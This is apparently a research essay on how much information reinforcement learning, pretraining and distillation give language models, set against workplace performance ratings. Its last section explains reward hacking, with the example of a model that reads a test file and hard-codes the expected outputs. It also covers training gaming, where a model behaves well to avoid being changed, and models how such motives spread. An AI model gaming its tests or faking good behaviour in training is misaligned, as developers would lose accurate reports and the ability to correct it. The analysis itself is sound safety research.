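DeepSeek increased the size of V4-Pro's pretraining updates from a small start to 94.4 million tokens each. At 3 bits per token, Toby Ord's figure for most of pretraining, an update of that size carries up to 283 million bits. Much of that is irreducible uncertainty in the text, and the parameters couldn't store that much from every update. At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, they can store 3 to 6 trillion bits in total. Spread over 33 trillion training tokens, that is 0.1 to 0.2 bits per token, or 9 to 18 million bits per update of that size. This estimate is rough because researchers measured storage in much smaller models.

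Other developers use smaller updates. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports updates of 4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens each, or 16.8 million tokens, which carry up to 50 million bits.

Each R1-Zero update used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, so its 512 correctness verdicts carry at most 512 bits. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer inside the required tags. If both rewards are all-or-nothing, their sum has three possible values and can carry up to 1.58 bits per attempt, but the tag reward adds no information once the model always uses the tags. The real total is more likely to be below 512 bits than above it. If every question had a single right answer, Hernandez's limit of 4.1 bits for 16 attempts would lower the maximum to 131 bits.

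One verdict and one rating carry similar amounts of information, so nearly all the difference between an R1-Zero update and a review comes from pooling many verdicts. A company can also pool feedback by asking several people to rate the same employee, but it gains much less because they all judge the same performance, while R1-Zero's verdicts cover 32 different questions and many different attempts. Ten raters with a reliability of 0.52 and independent errors would together provide 1.8 bits about the employee's performance, and 512 such raters would provide only 4.6 bits.

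By the lower estimate, a pretraining update carries about 18,000 times as much information as an R1-Zero update can. The R1-Zero update carries at most about 1,000 times as much as a rating. So the gap narrows in this row, although a factor of several hundred may remain. A single update also changes a model only slightly. R1-Zero's pass rate on AIME, the mathematics competition, took thousands of updates to rise from 15.6% to 77.9%.

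### Per hour of work

To compare a model's tokens with an employee's hours, we need a speed. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed* gives 78.1 tokens per second for a later version of V4-Pro. At that speed, 10,000 tokens take about two minutes and a million take 3.6 hours. A pass/fail reward then delivers at most 28 bits per hour of work for the shorter episodes and 0.28 for the longer ones. (Time spent waiting for tests and other tools would lower both figures.)

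If we round the employee's rating up to one bit, she gets one bit per 2,000 hours. The model's rate is 56,000 times as high with short episodes and 560 times as high with long ones.

The pretraining entries use the same speed so that all three columns have the same unit, though in practice a training program processes text far faster. The estimate of 0.1 to 0.2 bits per token is 1,000 to 2,000 times the per-token limit for an episode of 10,000 tokens, which fits Thinking Machines' rough factor of 1,000 for episodes of thousands of tokens. For a million-token episode, the factor is 100,000 or more, so long episodes are much closer to the annual rating than to pretraining.

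Hours of work can also be measured by how long a person would need for the same job. In Ord's example, OpenAI's o3 used about a million output tokens on a task that takes a person an hour and a half. If a model receives one reward per task of that length, it still gets feedback about 1,300 times as often per hour of work as an employee rated once every 2,000 hours.

### Month-long tasks

Suppose a developer trains a model on projects that would take a person a month, or 167 hours. If the model uses as many tokens per hour of human work as o3, one project takes about 111 million tokens. At 78.1 tokens per second, that's about 400 hours, or 16 days of continuous running. The model gets at most one bit per 400 hours, which is only five times the employee's rate.

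The model would get about 5 bits from 2,000 hours of month-long projects. The employee could catch up if her manager added a specific comment, such as the one about the missed deadline, which was worth 4 bits.

Models may reach such projects fairly soon. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the length of task models can complete doubled every four months in METR's original plot, and that the update adds much longer tasks. Getting from an hour and a half, o3's level in the spring of 2025, to a month takes about seven doublings. At four months per doubling, models would get there around the middle of 2027. At METR's earlier rate of seven months, they would get there in 2029. These dates are rough, partly because the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving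 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Long projects also make each bit more expensive. V4-Pro's peak price is $3.96 per million output tokens, so at list prices a verdict costs 4 cents after 10,000 tokens, $4 after a million and $440 after a month-long project. But a developer can run many attempts at once. DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time with R1-Zero, then split them at random into 16 updates. If a developer ran 8,192 month-long projects side by side, they would finish in just over two weeks, cost about $3.6 million and return up to 8,192 bits to the same model. The model's rate therefore approaches the employee's per hour of work, but not per calendar month.

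Grading a month's work may also require judgment. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. For tasks that simple tests can't check, DeepSeek had V4 itself grade the attempts against written criteria, and trained it to grade better. These grades contain the grader's errors, as a manager's ratings do.

### Over a run or a career

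R1-Zero's 5.3 million verdicts carry 5.3 million bits only at a pass rate of 50%. If the training questions had been about as hard for the model as AIME was, the average verdict would have started at 0.62 bits or less and peaked at 1 bit as the pass rate rose. At 131 bits per update, the figure for questions with a single answer, the total would still be 1.4 million bits.

Forty ratings carry at most 93 bits. If the employee changes so much from year to year that she learns something new from each rating, 21 to 33 of those bits concern her performance. If she performs at the same level throughout and the raters' errors are independent, the forty ratings together carry about 3 bits about her performance. The gap doesn't narrow in this row, because the verdicts outnumber the ratings by more than 100,000 to one.

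A large company also produces a lot of feedback. One with 100,000 employees would give out as many ratings in 53 years as R1-Zero received verdicts. But those ratings are spread across many people, and nobody can combine what they all learned in one person. All of R1-Zero's verdicts changed the same set of parameters, which a developer can copy to as many computers as it likes, so every conversation with the model can draw on the whole training run.

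Developers can combine what separate models have learned. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist versions of V4, in fields such as mathematics and programming, using reinforcement learning on each. It then merged them into one student model through on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer, and a specialist gives its own probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. DeepSeek avoided a method that needs less computing power but uses only the probabilities of the tokens the student wrote, because its updates are noisier and training often becomes unstable.

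This brings the specialists' lessons together in one model but adds no new information about what earns a reward. The employee in the insurance office also passed on some of what she knew when she trained a new colleague, but she had to put it into words, and he had to understand and remember it.

### How much do people learn from ratings?

An entrepreneur starting her second company has seen her first either succeed or fail. If one company in ten succeeds, that outcome gave her 0.47 bits on average, and it may have taken five years. Counting only the outcome, she learned even more slowly than the employee. But she may also have learned which suppliers deliver late, how long it takes to hire a good engineer and what customers complain about before they leave. She could have learned all of this whether the company succeeded or failed.

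The insurance employee learns in the same way. Suppose she reads and hears 10,000 words in a working day. At 3 bits per token, the ceiling used for pretraining, she receives about 40,000 bits a day and 10 million a year, nearly twice as many as R1-Zero received from all its verdicts. Most of these bits have nothing to do with how she should work, but one customer's complaint can be more useful to her than a rating.

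A model also reads a great deal during an episode, but with policy gradient it learns from that text only through differences in reward. The verdicts therefore account for nearly everything R1-Zero could learn from its attempts, while ratings account for very little of what an employee learns from her work. Comparing verdicts with ratings is a fair way to measure how much an evaluator tells a learner, but it greatly understates how fast the employee learns.

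It also understates how much her employer can teach her. A manager can correct a letter before it goes out or explain a difficult claim. If he gave her one comment worth 4 bits every week, she would get about 200 bits a year. That is hundreds of times what her rating provides, but still less than half the ceiling for one R1-Zero update.

Both learners also knew a great deal before they received this feedback. R1-Zero started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, it could store 1.3 to 2.7 trillion bits, and the verdicts could add at most a few millionths of that capacity. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, reinforcement learning supplies too few bits to teach a model language from scratch. Similarly, a rating of 3 means something only to a person who can already read, write letters and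 settle claims.

But the developer also chose the pretraining text, whereas the insurance company had no say in the employee's upbringing. Outcome rewards add to supervised training rather than replace it, so any narrowing of the gap applies only to the later stage of a model's training.

### Choosing people instead of changing them

An employer can also improve performance by choosing who does the work, even if nobody learns anything. Promoting one person out of eight applies log<sub>2</sub> 8, or 3 bits, of selection. If performance follows a bell curve, the best of eight people is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. If the company promotes the person with the highest rating and ratings have a reliability of 0.52, that person's performance is still on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean.

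Selection adds up over a career. If a company hires one applicant in 64 and then twice promotes one person in eight, it applies 6 + 3 + 3 = 12 bits of selection, and a person who reaches the top is one in 4,096. That is comparable to the 3 to 33 bits in a lifetime of ratings, but we shouldn't add the two figures, because companies often use the ratings to decide on promotions. The 12 bits improve performance only if each decision uses new and accurate evidence.

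Dismissals usually apply much less selection than promotions. Naming one person to dismiss from a team of 20 takes 4.3 bits, but keeping the other 19 applies only log<sub>2</sub>(20/19), or 0.07 bits, of selection. A dismissal may have a larger effect if it frightens the people who stay into working differently, which is training as well as selection.

Developers select too, for example when they train eight versions of a model and release the best. But they can also turn selection into training. For R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek used rejection sampling. It generated many answers, kept the good ones and fine-tuned the model on them, which made the model more likely to produce such answers. By contrast, the seven employees who miss a promotion don't acquire the winner's abilities, although they may try to copy her.

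## Do the bit counts predict what models learn?

The verdicts R1-Zero received in training could fill at most a few millionths of the model's storage. If that count is right, a very small adapter should be able to hold everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, but supervised training on enough text should exceed the adapter's capacity. Richer feedback should also make models learn faster. The storage prediction has held up well so far. Richer feedback does usually speed up learning, but not by the predicted amount.

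A blog post, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, tested learning speed on a very simple task. A small neural network had to memorize one number between 1 and *N*. When the training program showed it the number, the network learned it in two episodes, whatever the value of *N*. When the program only told it whether its guess was right, learning took 19 episodes for *N* = 10, 129 for *N* = 100 and 599 for *N* = 500. That is no better than blind guessing, which takes *N* attempts on average to hit the number once. The bit count predicts this slow learning, because nearly every verdict is an expected "wrong" and so carries little information. A language model usually starts with much more knowledge of its task, which makes its results harder to predict.

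### Small adapters

Thinking Machines tested the storage prediction by training adapters of different sizes. Most of a model's parameters are in large tables called matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or nearly 17 million numbers, a rank-1 adapter leaves the original numbers fixed and trains one new number for each row and one for each column, 8,192 in total. It then adds to each entry the product of its row's number and its column's number. Each additional rank adds another 8,192 numbers that work the same way. The researchers tested ranks from 1 to 512, compared each adapter with full training, and searched for the best step size in every case.

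The supervised tests used two datasets, one for instruction following and one for reasoning. The high-rank adapters kept up with full training throughout. The low-rank ones kept up at first, then fell behind at a point that depended on their rank. Once they ran out of capacity, they kept learning, but more slowly.

In reinforcement learning, a rank-1 adapter did as well as full training when researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH problems. They avoided Qwen models for this test because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves mathematics, which makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning adds. A larger run with a Qwen3 model and harder problems gave almost identical learning curves for every adapter size and for full training. Both the adapter models and the fully trained model also learned to check their work and backtrack.

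These results fit the bit count but are only a weak test of it. The rank-1 adapter for the Llama model has 3 million parameters, which can store about 6 million bits at 2 bits each. The MATH run supplied at most 320,000 bits. Filling the adapter would take at least 6 million pass/fail episodes. Supervised training could fill it with 60 million tokens if the model absorbed a tenth of a bit from each.

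Some differences between adapters had nothing to do with storage capacity. Adapters on the attention layers alone did worse than adapters on the other layers, even in reinforcement learning on MATH, where they had capacity to spare. In supervised training, 250 million adapter parameters on the attention layers learned less than 240 million on the others. Large batches also hurt adapters more than full training, and raising the rank didn't help. We can therefore use a bit count to rule out adapters that are too small, but not to guarantee that a large enough one will learn well.

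### Thirteen parameters

Morris and colleagues provide a harder test with their 13-parameter adapter, which can hold only 208 bits. Each parameter scales a fixed pattern of changes to many layers at once. The researchers derived these patterns from the model's own matrices and random numbers, and training could adjust only the 13 parameters.

The table shows the accuracy of the 7.6-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K after both kinds of training. Before training it scored 76%.

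| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised training needed 100 to 1,000 times as many parameters as reinforcement learning to reach the same accuracy. Morris and colleagues attribute this to the incidental detail in worked solutions, which uses up model capacity.

But lack of room can't be the whole explanation, because reinforcement learning found a setting of the 13 parameters that scores 91%, while supervised training settled on a worse one with the same number of parameters. The supervised loss is lowest at the setting that best predicts the worked solutions, including their wording, and that may not be the setting that solves the most problems. The two models also differed in their data as well as their training method, since the supervised model learned from other people's solutions and the reinforcement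 learning model learned from its own attempts. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training on a model's own outputs might behave differently.

The jump from 76% to 91% may overstate how much the model improved. For another set of runs, the paper cites other researchers' tests, which gave the same untrained model 88.2% on GSM8K. From that baseline, training 13 parameters adds less than four points. Averaged over six mathematics tests, most of them harder than GSM8K, training 13 parameters raised the score from 40.3% to 50.1%, while full training raised it to 55.2%. An adapter that takes up less space than a short sentence of plain text therefore gave about two-thirds of the improvement from full training.

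Llama models needed about ten times as many adapter parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and hardly improved with fewer than five. Larger models needed fewer adapter parameters than smaller ones to get close to their best score. If the adapter had to store the mathematics, we would expect its required size to depend mostly on the problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and that training mainly changes its style, for example by making it write longer solutions, though they tested only mathematics.

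### Feedback on every token

DeepSeek merged its specialist models by on-policy distillation, with each specialist as a teacher. A simple version of the method gives each token that the student writes the reward

log π<sub>teacher</sub>(token) − log π<sub>student</sub>(token),

where π is the probability that each model gives to the token after the same preceding text. A token that the teacher finds much less likely than the student does gets a large penalty.

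Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, illustrates this with a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, because they melt. The student treated the puzzle as pure arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher penalized the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning but not the final answer, which followed from the preceding text.

To measure the speedup, Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning for 70 updates, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than ten updates. The lab reported that learning from the teacher took 7 to 10 times fewer updates and 50 to 100 times less computation than reinforcement learning.

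The larger figure also reflects distillation's use of shorter texts and fewer attempts per update, which accounts for a further factor of about seven to ten. It leaves out the compute used to produce the teacher. Someone starting from the original model would have to run the reinforcement learning first, so distillation would increase the total compute by 1% or 2%. The experiment shows how much less compute it takes to learn a solution than to find it.

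A separate comparison used a larger teacher that already existed. Qwen's developers reported that reinforcement learning took 17,920 hours on graphics processors (GPUs) to bring a model to 67.6% on the 2024 AIME problems, while on-policy distillation took 1,800 hours and reached 74.4%. Thinking Machines Lab obtained a similar result with distillation, going from 60% to 70% in about 150 updates, and *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as independent confirmation. It confirms that distillation takes little computation, but the figure for reinforcement learning still comes from Qwen's developers. Thinking Machines Lab also estimated that distillation needed 9 to 30 times less computation than more supervised training would have, but they extrapolated the computation for that training to 2 million prompts and didn't run it.

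So per-token feedback speeds up learning, as the bit count predicts, but it reduced the number of updates by a factor of ten at most, even though an answer may contain thousands of tokens. Many of the teacher's grades probably carry little information, because the teacher and the student agree about most tokens.

Very few problems can also provide a lot of useful feedback. Thinking Machines Lab distilled the same teacher using 5,120 attempts at a single calculus question, and the student's AIME score came close to the teacher's. Almost all the information came from the teacher's probabilities, which reflect how it reasons in general, rather than from the answer to that question.

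### Feedback on every step

If a model stores the extra information from denser feedback, it should eventually need a larger adapter. Gernitis's *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (2026), a student project at Stanford, tested this in 54 runs that trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MATH problems with three kinds of feedback. The first was an outcome reward for a correct answer. The second was a process reward, for which a separate model scored how likely each line of the solution was to be on the right track, without seeing the correct answer. The third was distillation from an 8-billion-parameter teacher.

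Gernitis tested each kind of feedback with adapters of five sizes and with full training, three times each. The original model solved 37.5% of the test problems. The table shows the averages for the smallest adapter and for full training.

| Feedback | Rank-1 adapter | Full training |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| Process reward, at its best | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| Distillation | 42.7% | 42.0% |

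For every kind of feedback, the smallest adapter did as well as full training to within the test's error, which was about five points either way because the test used only 100 problems. Gernitis concludes that this falsifies the storage prediction, which seems too strong. Each run covered only 1,600 attempts of at most 1,536 tokens, or at most about 2.5 million tokens in total. A rank-1 adapter on all the layers of this model has roughly a million parameters and can store about 2 million bits. Unless the teacher supplied close to a bit per token, even the smallest adapter had enough room, and the storage prediction would also have been no difference. A better test would train for much longer or use adapters as small as those of Morris and colleagues.

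The accuracies are more informative than the comparison of adapter sizes. Distillation provided by far the most feedback and gave the smallest improvement. It rewarded the student for resembling the teacher, whose solutions averaged 3,200 tokens, about twice the length allowed in training. In the Thinking Machines Lab experiment, the teacher was a copy of the student after reinforcement learning, so the two differed mainly in what the teacher had learned from that training. In Gernitis's runs, the teacher and student also differed in size, habits and length of answers, so more of the feedback was about things that didn't help the student solve problems within the token limit.

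With the process reward, accuracy peaked between updates 20 and 40 and fell to zero by updates 60 to 80, both with every adapter size and with full training. The training program added up the scores of all the remaining lines in a solution, so solutions with more lines could earn more reward. Adding up the scores first made the advantages about nine times as large as in the other runs, which had the same effect as making the training steps nine times too big. The model then wrote longer and longer solutions until it reached the token limit without giving an answer. The scoring model never checked for a final answer, so it kept rewarding plausible lines. Dividing solutions into steps differently or penalizing length might have prevented the collapse.

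The number-guessing network had similar trouble when its reward grew as the guess got closer to the target. It needed 7,004 episodes for *N* = 10 and failed to learn within 10,000 for larger values. The blog post attributes this to the network collecting partial credit for near misses. The network learned far more slowly from the distance than from "right" or "wrong", even though the distance carries more information.

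Step-by-step feedback can also work well. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the STRIDE method, compared it with two others on five mathematics tests. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 37.0% after training with outcome rewards, 46.1% when a second model also gave every step a numerical score, and 51.1% with STRIDE, in which the second model commented on every step in words. The averages for a Llama model were much closer together: 32.3%, 33.5% and 36.0%. The two Qwen results without STRIDE come from an earlier paper.

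In STRIDE, when an attempt fails, the second model looks for the first mistake and explains it. The first model then sees the comments and tries again from that point and from earlier points in the same solution. Only a correct final answer earns a reward, so a bad comment wastes an attempt but doesn't directly teach the model anything wrong. When the researchers added numerical step scores to the reward, accuracy on MATH problems fell from 84.6% to 82.6%.

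The comments account for only part of the gain, because restarting from several points without comments raised accuracy on the same problems from 74.6% to 79.1%. But the full method also led to a correct answer 6.8% of the time on problems the model had always failed before, and ordinary policy gradient learns nothing from such problems.

### Learning from an error message

Programming tasks often return more than a pass or fail result, but ordinary outcome-based training discards the extra information. For example, suppose the tests crash the billing program and any of 100 lines could have caused the crash. If the error message names line 73, the line number alone provides up to 6.6 bits.

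*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) describes a way to train a model on written feedback without a separate teacher. The model writes an answer and receives feedback, such as an error message. The training program then gives the same model the question and the feedback, and calculates the probability it now assigns to each token of its original answer. In one example, the model wrote a function that lists the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback was "Don't include n." Given this feedback, the model assigned a lower probability to the part of its code that included *n*. Training moves the model towards these revised probabilities, so that it can later avoid the mistake without the feedback.

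On 131 competition programming problems, this method raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 27.9% to 48.8%, while an improved version of GRPO reached 41.2%. It matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. The researchers trained and evaluated the model on the same problems, using half of each problem's tests for training, so these scores measure how well the model learned those problems more than how well it would do on new ones.

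Hübotter and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the amount of feedback from how it is distributed across tokens. They averaged the method's judgments over each answer, so that every token got the same advantage, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, which shows that the extra information helped even without better credit assignment. Giving each token its own advantage helped further.

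They also compared the sources of information. After 60 updates, the model reached 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with its own earlier successes as examples, and 48.3% with both. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was pass or fail, the method used successful attempts to find mistakes in failed ones. It averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. Both methods received the same kind of pass-or-fail feedback, so some of the advantage came from extracting more information from it.

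The method depends on the model understanding the feedback. It helped larger models more than smaller ones, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did worse with it than with GRPO. A weak model may not be able to work out what an error message implies, even though the message has the same entropy whichever model reads it.

In a related approach, described in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the model reads a criticism of its first attempt, writes a second one, and then learns to produce the improved answer straight away. Companies have begun to use self-distillation too. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) gives Cursor's coding model Composer 2.5 as an example.

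Token-level judgments still have some of the noise of ordinary supervised training. *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* points out that a large difference between the teacher's and the student's probabilities may reflect style. An outcome reward carries less information but is usually a less biased guide to whether the answer is right.

### Why do a few bits go so far?

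Reinforcement learning often improves a language model noticeably within ten updates. If each update uses 512 verdicts, as R1-Zero's did, ten updates supply at most 5,120 bits. Ten updates of pretraining supply far more information but produce almost no noticeable improvement. Bit counts alone would suggest the opposite. The 2026 essay that described most supervised bits as noise with respect to the task starts from this puzzle.

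According to the essay, the few bits that reinforcement learning provides are concentrated on the task. The essay compares this with late pretraining, when developers reduce the step size. Random movements then average out better, and the loss drops quickly over hundreds or thousands of updates because the model can pick up regularities that the noise had hidden. That improvement covers everything in the training text. Reinforcement learning reduces the noise for one kind of task, so the model improves mainly at that task, while its other abilities stay about the same or get slightly worse.

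Several of the experiments support this answer. With 13 parameters, rewards for correct answers were more effective than worked solutions, which contain far more bits. In Gernitis's runs, outcome rewards beat distillation. In STRIDE, adding numerical scores for every step worsened the results.

But aiming can't explain how a change of 208 bits makes a model much better at mathematics, because 208 bits are too few to hold a mathematics course. The rival explanation is that the model must already have the abilities, so training needs only a few bits to make the model use them.

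Training on a single problem provides evidence for it. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that one well-chosen problem raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Training on a set of about 1,200 problems that included this one gave the same score. The verdicts on one problem can reveal at most its answer, which provides 3.3 bits of information to a model that starts with a one-in-ten chance of finding it. That is too little information to specify how to solve hundreds of other problems.

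In the same study, much of the gain didn't depend on the reward. When the researchers removed the reward and kept only a term in the training objective that affects how varied the model's output is, the score still rose by 27.4 points.

### Training with coin tosses

Random rewards distinguish the two explanations more clearly. If a coin toss decides whether each attempt gets a reward, the rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the debate, reports that random rewards raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model's accuracy on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on the newer AIME problems from 2025.

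Researchers disagree about the cause. One proposal is that clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can move the probability of a token, might favor whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen tends to reason in the style of computer code, which helps with mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues against this proposal. Its calculations suggest that the bias from clipping is too small to teach the model anything, and it also reports gains in models other than Qwen. It attributes these gains partly to the strength of the starting model, since a model that is usually right gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

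Memorization is another possibility. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the Qwen model, given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, so it had probably seen many of them in pretraining. The paper also found that the standard chat format lowered the Qwen base models' scores considerably, so some of the apparent learning may be a model adapting to that format. On a new benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable improvements.

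*Probe with Participation Trophies* avoids memorized answers by generating new arithmetic problems. It trained saved versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, each from a different point in the model's development, with correct or random rewards. The table shows the average change in accuracy.

| Training before the test | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens of pretraining | +0.4 points | +0.5 points |
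| 3.9 trillion tokens of pretraining | +79.5 points | +4.3 points |
| The same, plus 5 billion tokens of mid-training | not comparable here | +26.8 points |

The last row covers only random rewards. Four of its eight runs rose from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5%. But the effect was unstable. Across twelve mid-training versions, the average change from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three.

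The researchers also gave two versions of the model the same attempts and the same coin tosses. When the attempts were written by the version from the end of pretraining, that version gained 0.6 points on average and the mid-training version gained 4.5. The mid-training version reached 80% in its best run, while the end-of-pretraining version never got past 9.5%. The effect of the same feedback therefore depended heavily on what the model had already learned.

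The model even improved when the researchers replaced the problems with random tokens, as long as they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Its best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. The instruction seems to have brought out a way of working that some of the random updates then strengthened.

These results show that abilities a model already has can account for large gains, but the reward still matters. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards improved OLMo-2 nearly twenty times as much as random ones did. The model could learn to solve the problems, but it needed rewards that marked which of its attempts were right.

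### Choosing between two methods

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled what a model knew before reinforcement learning. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model an invented arithmetic with eleven numbers, which had new names in every problem. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, which suits working forward through the operations. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which suits working backward from the result. The model could use either method.

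Supervised training used only forward solutions for one version of the model, only backward solutions for another, and both for a third, with the method assigned to each problem at random. All three versions solved about 80% of short problems. The third version picked between the two methods more or less at random, and often gave a wrong answer when it picked the less suitable one.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues then trained all three with outcome rewards on longer problems. The forward-only version leveled off at about 60% and the backward-only version at about 50%. The version that knew both methods reached at least 95% in every run. It improved mostly by learning which method to use for each kind of problem, though it also made fewer mistakes in carrying out the methods. The researchers saw no new methods appear.

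There are four possible rules for assigning one of two methods to each of two kinds of problem, so identifying the right rule takes 2 bits. Learning that rule helps a model a great deal if it knows both methods, but hardly at all if it knows only one. The essay's explanation and its rival are therefore both partly right. The reward has to indicate which method is better, and the model has to know that method already.

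A bit count can predict an upper limit on the storage a change needs, and it explains why a model that hardly ever succeeds needs more supervised training first. It doesn't predict how much the model will improve. Two versions of OLMo-2 both solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems before reinforcement learning, so a verdict at that point carried 0.22 bits on average for either version. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run of one version solved 8.5% of the problems, and the best run of the other solved 55%.

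## Does a thin signal make gaming the evaluation more likely?

A model that already has two ways to approach a task needs very little feedback to learn which one scores better. One of them may satisfy the tests without doing the job. In the billing program, a model can repair the cause of the double charge, or it can read the test file, see which customers the tests use, and make the program print the expected totals for them. The second approach is reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring. In training gaming, the model behaves well because it is in training, and its motive is to score well or to keep developers from changing it. A model with that motive may do honest work as long as honest work scores best.

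### Can developers correct a motive directly?

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argue that AI will be much easier to control than people because developers can change a model from the inside. *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a reply by Steven Byrnes, quotes their reasoning. They write that if we could see and change everything in a human brain, we could calculate which changes to its connections would produce the behavior we want. Parents can't do this, so they rely on role models, rewards and punishments. A training program can do it to a model, which Pope and Belrose call white-box optimization. Developers can also control everything the model reads, reset its memory and repeat an experiment as often as they like.

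Pope and Belrose think this would remove even a secret plan to kill people, because the parts of the network that hold the plan could be used to improve performance instead. They expect gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters, to repurpose those parts.

Byrnes disagrees with both halves of the comparison. He credits evolution, more than parents, with making most people reasonably kind, so he doesn't think human upbringing shows how well rewards and punishments work. He also thinks the argument applies only to AI trained like the language models of 2023, which learned mostly by predicting human text. He expects powerful AI to learn more as brains do, with a reward-based method that he considers a much cruder way to edit desires than gradient descent. A person, for example, can harbor a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the brain doesn't necessarily overwrite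 it. Belrose replied in a comment on Byrnes's essay that the argument doesn't depend on language models and covers nearly any AI that developers train by white-box optimization, as opposed to "carrot-and-stick incentives".

In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, Nate Soares largely agreed with a friend who suspected that Pope and Belrose were assuming human feedback would stay as dense as it was then, which might not be true once AI makes top-level plans. Soares added that the more abstract the feedback gets, the less it ties the AI's motives to what people hoped for. Pope replied that Soares had misread their essay, and that he and Belrose had used "white box" to mean a method of optimization, which works even if nobody understands the network.

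This exchange took place in late 2023, before training on long episodes with one final score became common. Such training doesn't fit neatly into either of Belrose's categories. The program adjusts the parameters directly, as in white-box optimization, but its only information about the quality of the attempt is whether to reward or penalize it. Pope's reply addresses how the correction reaches the parameters, whereas Soares is worried about how much information the correction contains. If the wrong motive produced the successful attempt, a precise method will strengthen that motive just as precisely.

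### From one in a million to even odds

Suppose that one attempt in a million comes from a wish to pass the tests by any means, and the rest come from a wish to repair the program. The gaming attempts pass 90% of the time and the honest ones 60%. In each round, the training program keeps only the successful attempts and makes the model produce more like them. The odds of gaming then grow by a factor of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which is

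log<sub>2</sub> 1.5 = 0.58 bits per round.

Going from one in a million to even odds takes log<sub>2</sub> 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, so about 34 rounds are enough. The table shows how the number of rounds depends on the difference in pass rates.

| Gaming passes | Honest work passes | Bits per round | Rounds to even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 0.58 | 34 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.17 | 117 |
| 90% | 89% | 0.016 | about 1,240 |
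| 90% | 90% | 0 | never |

Twenty bits is very little compared with the 5.3 million that R1-Zero's verdicts could carry, so outcome rewards carry more than enough information to spread a motive through a model.

How fast a motive can spread depends on the task's difficulty. If honest work passes 1% of the time and gaming always passes, the odds of gaming grow a hundredfold each round, rising from one in a million to even in three rounds. So gaming has the greatest advantage on tasks that the model can't yet do honestly.

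Real training differs from this calculation in two ways. A policy gradient update usually takes a smaller step than a round that discards every failure. Training also can't reward a motive that never appears. Only about five of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts would have come from a one-in-a-million motive, and all five could have failed. A motive that starts at one in a thousand would appear regularly and reach even odds in 17 rounds.

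The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a version of this arithmetic for GRPO. In each batch, the logarithm of a behavior's weight grows in proportion to the average advantage of the attempts that show it. The developers measured how common various behaviors were before reinforcement learning and how much the reward favored each one. They fitted a single constant to one training run and compared the equation's predictions with 318 runs. The two measurements together predicted the changes better than starting frequency alone. The equation also predicted how far changes to the reward would suppress misbehavior, so developers can use the same selection to reduce a behavior they know about and can detect.

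### When the scores are equal

If both motives pass equally often, the verdict has zero mutual information with the motive, and more rounds won't separate the two. Sam Marks gives an example in a comment on Byrnes's essay. Suppose users press a thumbs-up button exactly when they are happy with an answer. A model whose goal is happy users and a model whose goal is button presses will earn the same reward throughout training.

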